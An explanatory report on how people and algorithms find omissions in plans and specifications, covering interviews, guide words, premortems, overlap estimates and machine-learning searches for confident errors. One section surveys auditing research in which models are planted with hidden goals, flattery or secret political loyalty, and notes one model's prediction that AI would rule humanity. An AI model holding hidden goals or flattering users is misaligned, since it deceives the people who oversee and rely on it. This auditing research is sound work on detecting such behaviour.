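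These figures count lines of text, some of which may repeat an earlier idea. In a smaller experiment, 20 doctoral students added an average of 4.5 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, but these additions covered only 2.9 items on the master list that their earlier objectives had not. They still missed about 9 of the 22 objectives they considered relevant.

The researchers think people miss objectives because their thinking is too shallow or too narrow. They asked 94 students why they had missed reasons for choosing a poster. In 36 per cent of the usable answers, students said they hadn't thought enough, and in 49 per cent they said they had thought about too few aspects. The researchers found further evidence of narrowness when they sorted the objectives from the first 2008 experiment into four categories. The average student had listed 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and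 0.58 in their emptiest, while a model of random recall predicted 1.84 and 1.36.

However, that comparison is biased, because they picked each student's fullest category after seeing the results. Chance alone makes some categories fuller than others. If someone draws 6 objectives at random from 14 that are split almost evenly among four categories, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 on average and the emptiest about 0.6. The students' results were very close to those numbers, so the analysis gives little reason to think that the students recalled objectives in clusters.

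Categories have also had mixed results as a remedy. Students who saw category headings from the start wrote longer lists, but missed as many items on the master list as students without headings, 7.9 on average. A third group, who saw four sample objectives first, missed 10.8. The researchers suggest that examples can anchor people's thinking, a known effect in memory experiments. But that group's own lists were no shorter once the researchers allowed for the four samples, so it is less certain that the samples did harm than that they failed to help. Bond and colleagues recommend that people write a list alone, try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's.

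### Tacit knowledge and criteria that change

In the poster survey, only 6 per cent said they could not put their objectives into words. For everyday choices, people seem to forget objectives far more often than they fail to express them. But a survey is a poor way to measure tacit knowledge, since people may not realise they are using it. Polanyi's standard example was recognising a friend's face, which most people can do without being able to say which features they rely on.

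Tacit knowledge in a workplace is often ordinary. A receptionist may phone one confused patient the day before every appointment without thinking of the call as a rule. If asked to describe the reminder system, the receptionist would mention only the letters the office sends. An observer who spent a day at the desk would see the call and could ask about it.

Another way to reach such knowledge is to show people results and ask them to judge. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a language model's outputs. The tool suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks for them, while the practitioners graded sample outputs as good or bad. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and sometimes to reinterpret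 old ones. The researchers call this criteria drift.

Some drift recovers an omission, when the person would always have rejected a certain kind of output but had never pictured it. But the practitioners also sometimes reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model tended to do, which may amount to lowering the standard. We can't tell the two apart from this study, because it had only nine participants and no record of what they would have accepted beforehand. It does suggest that people should look at some outputs before they settle on their criteria.

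### Interviews

Interviews are the usual way to draw out requirements. In a structured interview, an analyst works through prepared questions. In laddering, a related technique, the analyst asks why each answer matters or how the person would achieve it. Other techniques give people something to do. In card sorting, they group cards with concepts on them and explain the groups. In protocol analysis, they think aloud while performing a task.

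*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviews the experiments that compared these methods. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective, while card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not appear to matter, which is surprising and may reflect the tasks in the experiments more than real projects.

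A later review by Dieste and Juristo (2011) found only 30 usable experiments, which covered 43 techniques and 50 different measures of success, so few addressed the same question. Many counted how much information an analyst obtained, but an interview can yield many facts and still miss the important one. These experiments seldom had a complete list of requirements, which is needed to calculate recall (the share of requirements found).

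Interviews also depend on choosing the right person. A perfect interview with the lander's programmers would not have revealed the false signals from the legs.

### Checklists and reading by scenario

In an inspection, several people read a finished specification separately and then meet to combine their lists of faults. Some read however they like, and others use a checklist of general questions, such as whether the document defines every input.

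In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili tested a third approach. Each reader followed a "scenario", a set procedure for finding one class of fault. One reader on a team looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and another for missing or ambiguous functions. Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, inspected two specifications with known faults.

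Teams that used scenarios found roughly a third more faults than other teams. Readers with a scenario were better at finding the faults it targeted and no worse at finding the rest. Readers with a checklist did no better than readers with no method. When teams met to combine their lists, they lost about as many faults as they gained.

The checklist failed even though it seems the obvious remedy for forgetting. A general question such as "is anything missing?" gives the reader no procedure to follow and resembles the "review your list" instruction that helped so few business students. But the experiment counted all kinds of faults, not only omissions, and other studies have not always reproduced the result. Porter and Votta (1998) found a similar advantage among professional developers, while Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) found none for teams of students.

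### Completeness criteria for control software

For software that controls a physical process, reviewers can ask much more precise questions. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software Requirements Analysis for Real-Time Process-Control Systems*, describe such software as a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. They call a specification complete if it separates the desired program from every undesired program that someone might build. That is an ideal, and they derive from it rules that a reviewer can check, including these:

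- In every state, the specification must give a response to every possible input.
- It must also say what to do if an expected input never arrives.
- Data must have an age limit, after which the software stops relying on it.
- The software must know how to bring its picture of the process up to date when it starts, or restarts after an interruption.

The first rule can be stated exactly in logic. A specification's conditions must together cover every case, so joining them with "or" must give a statement that is always true. Suppose a boiler specification says to open a valve when the pressure is above 100 and to close it when the pressure is below 100. "Above 100 or below 100" is false at exactly 100, so the specification omits that case. A reviewer can find this omission without knowing anything about boilers.

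A reviewer who applied the age rule to the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors would have had to ask how old a contact signal could be before the software ignored it, and the fatal signal was an old one. Jaffe and colleagues published the rule eight years before the accident, so they didn't choose it to fit. Even so, a reviewer in 1999 might not have applied it to that signal.

The rules work on the inputs and states already in the specification, so a rule about a sensor's values won't reveal that the sensor was left out.

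### Guide words and control structures

Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team takes each part of a design, states what should happen there, and combines that intention with each of these guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Versions for software add early and late. If the intention is "coolant flows from the tank to the reactor", then "no" gives no flow and "reverse" gives flow from the reactor to the tank. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the design already deals with it. If it doesn't, the team may have found an omission. The procedure is mechanical enough for a language model to follow.

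Guide words make people consider events they would not have brought up themselves. But they also produce many meaningless or harmless combinations, and someone has to work through all of them. The method also starts from the parts in the design, so it can easily miss a problem that arises between parts that all work as intended.

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, with such problems in mind. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to:

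- fail to give it
- give it at all
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might do one of these things, such as a wrong belief about the state of the process. The lander's software gave the command "engines off", which is correct for a lander on the ground, because it had wrongly registered a landing.

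In a controlled experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with two older methods: fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through the ways each component can fail. Twenty-one students analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system for avoiding aircraft collisions. They identified more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA, but took longer. The experiment was small, and finding more requirements does not necessarily mean finding more of the important ones. The experiment did not include HAZOP, and the case for HAZOP rests mainly on its long use in industry.

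### Premortems

A premortem is much less formal. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts it with an ordinary critique, in which people say what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed badly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have read them all, and the project manager revises the plan.

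The premortem is partly meant to make criticism polite. Collins's *The premortem* recounts one of Klein's cases, in which the method brought out what members of a team building planning software for military air campaigns already knew. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said the program would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but had been reluctant to mention it.

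In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Supporters often cite the 30 per cent figure for the benefit, but Collins points out that the research did not show what Klein says it found, which is that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

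Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence in a plan. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five procedures. In Collins's account, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who judged a plan for responding to a security breach, but imagining success did not have that effect. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group.

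Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but it isn't evidence that they found the omissions, because they could lose confidence in a plan for the wrong reasons.

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared premortems with brainstorming, is the best test of what premortems find. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which surprises had come up. Expert raters judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and had proposed better changes. The premortem teams were also better at identifying the real surprises. That last result comes close to measuring recall, but the study had only about twenty teams and a single plan.

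EFCOG, a group of contractors at US government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, and reports that they greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. This is weaker evidence than Gallop's comparison because it comes from practitioners judging a method they had chosen.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less overconfident, but also led them to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An outside cause can still point to a requirement missing from a specification. For example, the system may need to cope with bad weather. That is a reason to ask, for each cause,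 what the plan should say about it.

### A clinic switches to text messages

Consider an invented plan, which might fill a page but comes down to this:

> From 1 March the clinic will stop posting appointment reminders and send text messages instead. Forty-eight hours before each appointment, the booking system will text the patient the date, the time and the doctor's name. Patients who cannot attend can reply CANCEL. We expect fewer missed appointments and lower postage costs.

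A small team could apply guide words to the central step, "the system texts the patient 48 hours before the appointment".

| Guide word | What happens | What the plan omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | The patient has no mobile phone and gets nothing | Another way to reach these patients |
| More | A patient with two appointments gets two texts and takes the second for a correction | A single message that covers both |
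| Part of | The text lacks the instruction to fast, which used to be in the letter | Instructions on how to prepare |
| As well as | A relative who shares the phone reads the message too | The patient's consent, or discreet wording |
| Reverse | The patient texts a question back | Someone to read the replies |
| Other than | The number now belongs to a stranger | A way to keep numbers up to date |
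| Early | The text for a Monday appointment goes out on Saturday, when nobody can fill a cancelled slot | A timing rule that allows for weekends |
| Late | A patient books for tomorrow, after the 48-hour mark has passed | A rule for appointments at short notice |

Suppose the same clinic holds a premortem. The staff imagine that it is September, patients are missing more appointments than before, and the clinic has gone back to letters. The receptionist writes that nobody read the replies, and that many patients thought a message from an unknown number was a scam. The nurse writes that patients ate breakfast before their blood tests. A doctor remembers patients who cannot read English and used to take the letter to a neighbour. The manager writes that some patients had no mobile phone, and that nobody told the others the letters would stop. The manager adds that nobody had counted missed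 appointments before the change, so the clinic couldn't tell when things began to get worse.

The team found eight omissions with guide words and seven with the premortem. Both methods found the patients without phones, the fasting instruction and the unread replies. Only the guide words led to the timing problems, which come from applying "48 hours" to a calendar and are less likely to come up when people imagine how a plan failed. The fear of scams and the missing announcement came only from the premortem, because the message works as planned and the problem is how patients react. The tallies are invented, so they don't show which method is better, but the two methods should find different kinds of omissions in many plans.

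The team could still miss something after using both methods. Suppose that some patients with dementia kept their appointments because a daughter or son saw the letter on the kitchen table. Nobody at the clinic knows this, so the team might not think of it however hard they try. They might find out by asking the families, or by running a trial with fifty patients before the clinic stops sending letters.

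### Estimating how many omissions remain

If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many omissions both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer of the clinic's plan finds 12 real omissions and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, or 60 per cent. If those 10 are a fair sample of all the omissions, the first reviewer's recall is about 60 per cent overall. The 12 omissions on the first list are then 60 per cent of the total, which makes the total 20. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* omissions, with *m* in common, the estimate is

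N = a × b / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different omissions, so about 4 are still hidden.

The calculation assumes that one reviewer finding an omission doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious omissions and miss the obscure ones. Imagine a plan with 10 easy omissions and 20 hard ones. Each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy omission and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each finds 9 easy and 2 hard ones, or 11 in all. Both find 8.1 of the same easy ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 10) and 0.2 of the same hard ones (0.1 × 0.1 × 20), or 8.3 in all. The estimated total is then 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 14.6. Together the reviewers have found 13.7 different omissions, so they would conclude that about one remains, when more than 16 do.

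In the extreme case, neither reviewer can see a certain kind of omission. If the clinic's plan has another 10 omissions that only a patient would notice, two members of staff will still find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, and the estimate will still be 20 when the true number is 30. Reviewers with more similar training and experience are likely to share more of these blind spots, and the same concern applies to two copies of one language model.

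The estimate can also be too high, because reviewers who look for different things will find few of the same omissions. The clinic's guide words and premortem found 8 and 7 omissions, with 3 in common, which gives an estimate of about 19 under the formula. But the two methods direct people to different problems, so the overlap would probably be small even if few omissions remained. The estimate would be too high for the same reason if readers followed different scenarios, as in the experiment by Porter and colleagues.

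Software engineers have applied the method to inspections since the early 1990s. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) tested several versions and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with few inspectors, so they recommended using at least four. With more reviewers, the estimate can account for some omissions being harder to find than others, but not for omissions that none of the reviewers can see. A clinic could improve its estimate by including a patient among the reviewers.

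## How does machine learning search for unknown unknowns, and does the method carry over to specifications?

Trained models, like reviewers, have blind spots. A classifier can misclassify a whole category of inputs without any sign of error. Machine-learning researchers have spent more than a decade building algorithms, and games that pay their players, to find such categories.

In machine learning, "unknown unknowns" usually means something narrower than facts nobody has thought of. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* uses the term for examples on which a model is confident but wrong. "Confident errors" is a clearer name. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a model whose training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. The model can learn to classify by colour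 alone, and will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Anyone who sees the picture can tell it is a dog. The error therefore resembles a requirement that people would recognise if shown it, rather than one that nobody knows.

### Why the model's confidence doesn't help

A classifier typically returns a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A common way to improve it, called active learning, is to ask people to label the inputs with the lowest scores. This catches low-confidence mistakes, but it would miss the white dog, which gets a high score because colour separated the two animals perfectly in training. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost object in *Beat the Machine* that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look".

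Checking a random sample is little better when the errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues consider a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech. Suppose 0.1 per cent of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of page. Among 20,000 pages, 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find it, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged.

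Confident errors can also come from something the model has no data on. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented first-year student who is struggling with maths and spends little time on the course videos. Most of the earlier students in the model's data already knew the subject, and those who spent little time on the videos tended to pass. The model therefore confidently predicts a pass, the teachers don't step in, and the student fails. Unlike the shape of the white dog's nose, which was visible in the picture, students' prior knowledge was missing from the course data.

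### Guided exploration with a bandit

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the search as a problem of spending a person's time well. They assume no access to the model's workings or its training data. The system's designer picks a critical class *c*, meaning a label that does harm when it is wrong, and a confidence threshold. The pool to search is every test input that the model labelled *c* with confidence above the threshold. A person can supply the true label of any input in the pool, but only *B* times. The utility of asking about an input *x* is

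u(x) = [1 if the true label is not c, otherwise 0] − γ × cost(x)

where the cost of a label lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much that cost matters. The task is to choose *B* inputs, one after another, so that their utilities add up to as much as possible. In the experiment with pictures, every label cost 1 and γ was 0.2, so a confident error was worth 0.8 and a correct prediction lost 0.2.

The algorithm first sorts the pool into groups that a person can describe. A standard data-mining program proposes patterns, which are combinations of conditions such as "contains *plot* but not *dull*" for film reviews. A pattern scores well if it is short and the inputs it covers resemble one another, in both their features and the model's confidence, while differing from the inputs under other patterns. The algorithm repeatedly picks the pattern with the best balance of score and number of new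 inputs covered, until every input belongs to a group. Grouping should help because the model probably treats similar inputs similarly, so if one is a confident error, its neighbours may be too.

It then has to decide which group to ask about next. A gambler faces the same choice with a row of slot machines, since money spent on the machine that has paid best so far can't go to machines that have had few tries. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. The algorithm asks about one input from each group, and from then on picks the group with the highest value of

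average utility so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where *n* is the total number of labels so far and *nᵢ* is the number spent on that group. Suppose there are two groups, and one has yielded 10 confident errors in 20 labels while the other has yielded 1 in 4. With the utilities from the picture experiment, their averages are 0.3 and 0.05. The square-root term adds 0.56 to the well-sampled group and 1.26 to the other, for totals of 0.86 and 1.31. The next question therefore goes to the group with the poorer record, because four labels are too few to write it off.

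A slot machine's odds stay the same, but labelling uses up a group, so old results become less informative. In the full version, Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of each old result in proportion to how much the group has shrunk since then. If a group had 80 unlabelled inputs after a certain result and has 40 left, that result now counts half as much.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets: two sets of sentences about films, a set of Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The algorithm could query 20 per cent of the inputs in the pool. They measured regret, the gap between the utility the algorithm collected and what it would have collected by always picking the best group. Their bandit algorithm had the lowest regret of the bandit algorithms on three datasets, but an existing one did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The complete method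 also beat choosing inputs at random, choosing the least confident ones in the pool, and choosing those least like the training data. On the pictures, it repeatedly queried groups that turned out to be white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often queried white cats, which the model had seen in training.

The method assumes that confident errors clump together and that the recorded features can describe the clumps. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that without such features, no learning algorithm would do better than blind search. For three of the datasets, the researchers created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data, which largely guaranteed that the errors would clump. The Amazon reviews are a more natural test, since the model was trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, and the new bandit lost its lead there.

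### Paid games and the value of variety

Attenberg and colleagues had earlier relied on people for the search, paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web pages that would fool a classifier. It took several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for a human verdict and couldn't tell how well they were doing. When the researchers showed the classifier's answer immediately, workers went for the easy errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier flagged. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version made the two types of error separate tasks and paid in proportion to the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents. Rewarding reviewers for each omission they report could cause similar problems.

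The final game found errors at a higher rate than checking a sample of pages spread evenly across the confidence scores. For the hate-speech classifier, 27 per cent of the pages that players submitted exposed an error, compared with 9 per cent of the sample. For the adult-content classifier, the figures were 25 and 16 per cent. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labelled an offensive page harmless with full confidence. The errors had patterns in common, which is some evidence that confident errors cluster even when nobody has planted them. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the game with an algorithm. Players receive a readable rule that approximates how the model reaches its confident predictions, and they try to contradict that rule.

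Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that Lakkaraju's utility counts the tenth white chihuahua as highly as the first error of a new type. In their own test with cats and dogs, the best possible bandit policy mostly returned tabby cats near a cage. They proposed to value a set of finds by how much of the pool it helps to explain:

U = sum over all inputs x of [confidence in x × similarity of x to the nearest error found]

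Finding a second error close to the first adds little, because the first already explains most of the same neighbours. An error in a crowded region adds more than an isolated one. The algorithm repeatedly queries the input with the highest expected gain, and it reached about 61 per cent of the value achievable if the locations of all the errors were known in advance.

But *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) reports that a much simpler strategy, asking about the inputs on which the classifier is least confident, consistently scored higher on Bansal and Weld's own measure, on all four of their datasets. These predictions are still fairly confident, because every input in the pool is above the confidence threshold. Lakkaraju and colleagues had found that the same strategy did worse than theirs, though they measured regret. So it is unclear how much the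 more complex algorithms add.

### Learning an agent's blind spots

The same problem arises when an AI agent learns in a simulator that lacks something important. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a simulated road with no ambulances. A car trained there will keep driving when a real ambulance approaches, because it cannot represent the difference between an ambulance and other vehicles. The paper calls a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

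Under this definition, one unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions proves that it is safe, since the next car on the same stretch of road might be an ambulance. Likewise, one unacceptable result that a specification permits shows that something is wrong with it, but even a hundred acceptable results don't rule out a flaw.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared ways for an expert to help find an agent's blind spots. In a demonstration, the expert does the task and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. This can produce false alarms, because both actions may be fine, and it can miss blind spots, because a good driver may never enter the dangerous situations in which the agent would fail. In a correction, the agent acts and the expert objects, which gives more direct evidence but requires someone to supervise the agent. A program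 then uses this feedback to predict blind spots in states the expert never saw. This works only if blind spots correlate with features the agent can perceive. For example, a car that cannot identify ambulances may still detect a large vehicle in an unusual colour.

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) infers an agent's blind spots from its behaviour, and correctly identified that a simulated agent could not tell red from green. But when 30 per cent of the agent's actions were noise, a version of the method that did not account for noise misclassified the agent's resulting errors as further blind spots.

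### Language models as investigators

A chatbot can go wrong in more ways than a cat-and-dog classifier, so recent work searches for descriptions of bad behaviour as well as individual errors. *Domino* (2022) looked for groups of inputs on which a model made systematic errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a tree search to go from a language model's individual failures to recurring types of failure. Increasingly, a second language model does the searching by writing prompts, reading the replies and proposing what the first is doing wrong.

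*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches over categories of ordinary questions, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One of its algorithms summarises what the worst questions so far have in common, then tries related categories as well as random ones. This is much like the bandit's trade-off, except that another model does the labelling. Across seven models and 12 written principles, the search found serious violations with fewer questions than random sampling. One violation was a prediction that AI would rule humanity, which came up most readily in response to requests in Chinese for a numbered timeline of future technology. It seems unlikely that anyone would have thought to test that combination.

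In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) search combinations of prompt features in a similar way. They found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could answer "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the right answer. When they searched for such needless contradictions, 52 per cent of the final prompts for Haiku 4.5 produced one, compared with 9 per cent for the larger Opus 4.5. These are shares of the worst prompts the search could find, so they don't show how often users meet the problem. Someone also has to describe the type of failure before the search can find where it occurs.

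To measure recall, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Another agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to identify them.

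*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger version of the test, with 56 models that each hid one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the target. With its best tool, which had another model write a wide range of opening texts for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. A run counted as a success if one of the investigator's ten guesses was right, so even a successful run could leave several false leads. Some tools that produced good evidence by themselves didn't help, because the investigator rarely used them, couldn't tell useful evidence from irrelevant output, or failed to turn the evidence into the right theory.

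Comparing two versions of a model seems easier. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model a hidden persona and had another model describe how the copies' replies differed. They tested each description on fresh replies before accepting it. They recovered the persona in every run, and in 65 per cent of the topics they tried. They chose personas that would show up clearly in open-ended text, so subtler changes would probably be harder to find.

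Such checks matter because investigators report many patterns that aren't real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of reported patterns that were false, for questions such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. For ordinary methods driven by language models, the share was at least 40 per cent and sometimes close to 100. Testing each pattern on new data reduced it to around 10 per cent, but also lost 36 per cent of the true discoveries for the same number of queries. The paper's own method recovers some of those discoveries by adjusting the standard of evidence to the number of patterns it actually tests.

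### Judging the cases a specification permits

All these searches need a pool of inputs and someone who can say whether each answer is right. A specification comes with neither. The nearest equivalent to the pool is the set of cases the specification permits, each consisting of some circumstances and an outcome. A language model could generate such cases, and the people responsible could say which ones they would refuse to accept. Each case they reject probably reveals an omission. None of the experiments above tested this on a plan or a requirements document, so the argument for it rests on analogy.

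For the invented clinic that replaces its letters with text messages, a generator could vary the patient's age, language, phone and type of appointment. One case might read: "A patient due for a fasting blood test receives the date, the time and the doctor's name, eats breakfast and comes in." The plan permits this, but the nurse would reject it at once. Without the case, the nurse might never have thought to mention fasting. The approach suits requirements that people would recognise if shown, and it also helps with those they know but forgot to write down.

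A bandit algorithm would now select more blood-test cases, because that group has already revealed an omission. The clinic needs only one such case before it adds "include instructions on how to prepare", so Bansal and Weld's preference for variety fits better. If someone amends the plan after each rejection, much of the repetition stops anyway, because the new sentence removes similar cases from the pool.

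The number of questions is a bigger problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues drew their pool from about 12,500 test pictures and could request labels for about a fifth of it, which probably meant hundreds of labels. A clinic manager might have the patience for thirty questions. That would hardly allow more than one question per group, so the choice of groups would matter much more than the bandit algorithm that picks among them.

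People's judgements are also less settled than the label on a picture of a dog. The receptionist and the doctor might disagree about texts to a shared phone, or change their minds as they see more cases, as practitioners using EvalGen did. Even after a case is rejected, someone still has to decide whether the clinic's missing instruction should cover fasting, all preparation, or everything that used to be in the letter.

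Looking at behaviour is sometimes only slightly better than reading the specification. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), language models looked for flaws in the task definitions of a benchmark for AI agents. Given only the definitions, five models together found 83.3 per cent of the flaws on a reference list. When they also had summaries of what agents did with the tasks, they found 87.5 per cent. The summaries were brief, and fuller records might have helped more, but generated cases have to be useful enough to justify the time people spend on them.

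| Method | What it searches | Who judges | What a find costs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | One person's knowledge | The person interviewed | Part of an hour or so of talk | What they forget or never knew |
| Guide words | Deviations from each step of a design | The team | Working through many harmless combinations | Parts absent from the design |
| Premortem | Imagined reasons for failure | The team | Part of a meeting | Causes nobody present can imagine |
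| Bandit search | A pool of confident predictions | A person who knows the right labels | Several labels, often many | Scattered errors, and those the features can't describe |
| Paid game | Whatever players submit | Trusted checkers | Up to 50 cents, plus checking about four pages | What players don't think to try |
| Blind-spot learning | Situations in demonstrations or corrections | An expert | The expert's time, or a supervised mistake | Situations that never come up |
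| Language-model investigator | Replies to prompts it writes | Another model, sometimes a person | Computing time and false leads | Behaviour its prompts don't bring out |
| Generated cases | Outcomes a specification permits | The people responsible | Their time on every case shown | Conditions the generator leaves out |

### Conditions the generator leaves out

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a community health centre that has no CT scanner. Some of its patients have lung cancer, but their records give the cause of their cough as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on those records will not discover the third disease without a new measurement, even if it gets more records of the same type. Zhang and colleagues suspect a hidden class when a model still performs poorly after training on much more data, and they then test additional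 features. But they have to assume that the model's confident predictions are correct, so their method can't handle confident errors caused by a missing feature.

A generator of cases has the same limit. Some of the clinic's patients with dementia depended on relatives seeing the letter, but a generator that varies only the patient, the phone and the appointment will never produce a case about who else reads the post. Staff shown the case "a patient with dementia receives a text" might accept it, or they might wonder how these patients had been remembering their appointments. If they wondered, the visible feature, dementia, would have led them towards the hidden one, the relatives' role, much as the size of an unfamiliar vehicle might be a warning sign for the car, though they would still have to phone the families to find out.

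A generator can miss outcomes as well as circumstances. The computers on F-22 fighters crashed at the international date line. A generator that drew routes from all over the globe would soon have produced one across the Pacific, but if every case ended with the aircraft arriving safely, the buyers would have had nothing to reject. The generator would also have had to include cases where the navigation failed on the way.

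A language model trained on text about many aircraft and many clinics can probably list more conditions than one project team can, but its training is less likely to have covered this clinic's families. Building cases from records of what people actually do could help fill that gap. Rahn and colleagues trained their generators on public collections of real questions to chatbots, which let them search combinations that users might plausibly type. The clinic could use its complaints and telephone log. If the log shows daughters ringing to move their parents' appointments, the generator can include relatives in its cases, and somebody may ask how those relatives will hear about the next appointment.

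## Can an AI reviewer see what is missing from a document?

Judging generated cases takes up a lot of people's time. Giving a language model the document and asking what is missing takes less. Such a reviewer doesn't ask anyone questions, so it can draw only on the text and what it learned in training. It also has to detect what is absent, and language models have been much worse at this than at detecting what is present.

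### Finding deleted lines with the original to hand

In the easiest version of the task, the model also receives the complete original. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. They gave 14 language models the original and the shortened copy and asked for exactly the missing lines. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. A model that repeated the whole original would have perfect recall but very low precision.

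| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The researchers then reversed the task for three of the models, inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code changes. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder deletions are to find than insertions, because a reader can notice a line about Hogwarts in a Victorian poem without the comparison to the original that finding a deleted line requires.

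Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw information from other positions in a text. A deleted line has no position in the shortened copy, so the model has nothing there to attend to. To test this, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of underscores. Scores rose by 35.7 per cent of their previous value, averaged over three models and both markers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3 with the "missing line" marker. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help a human reader too.

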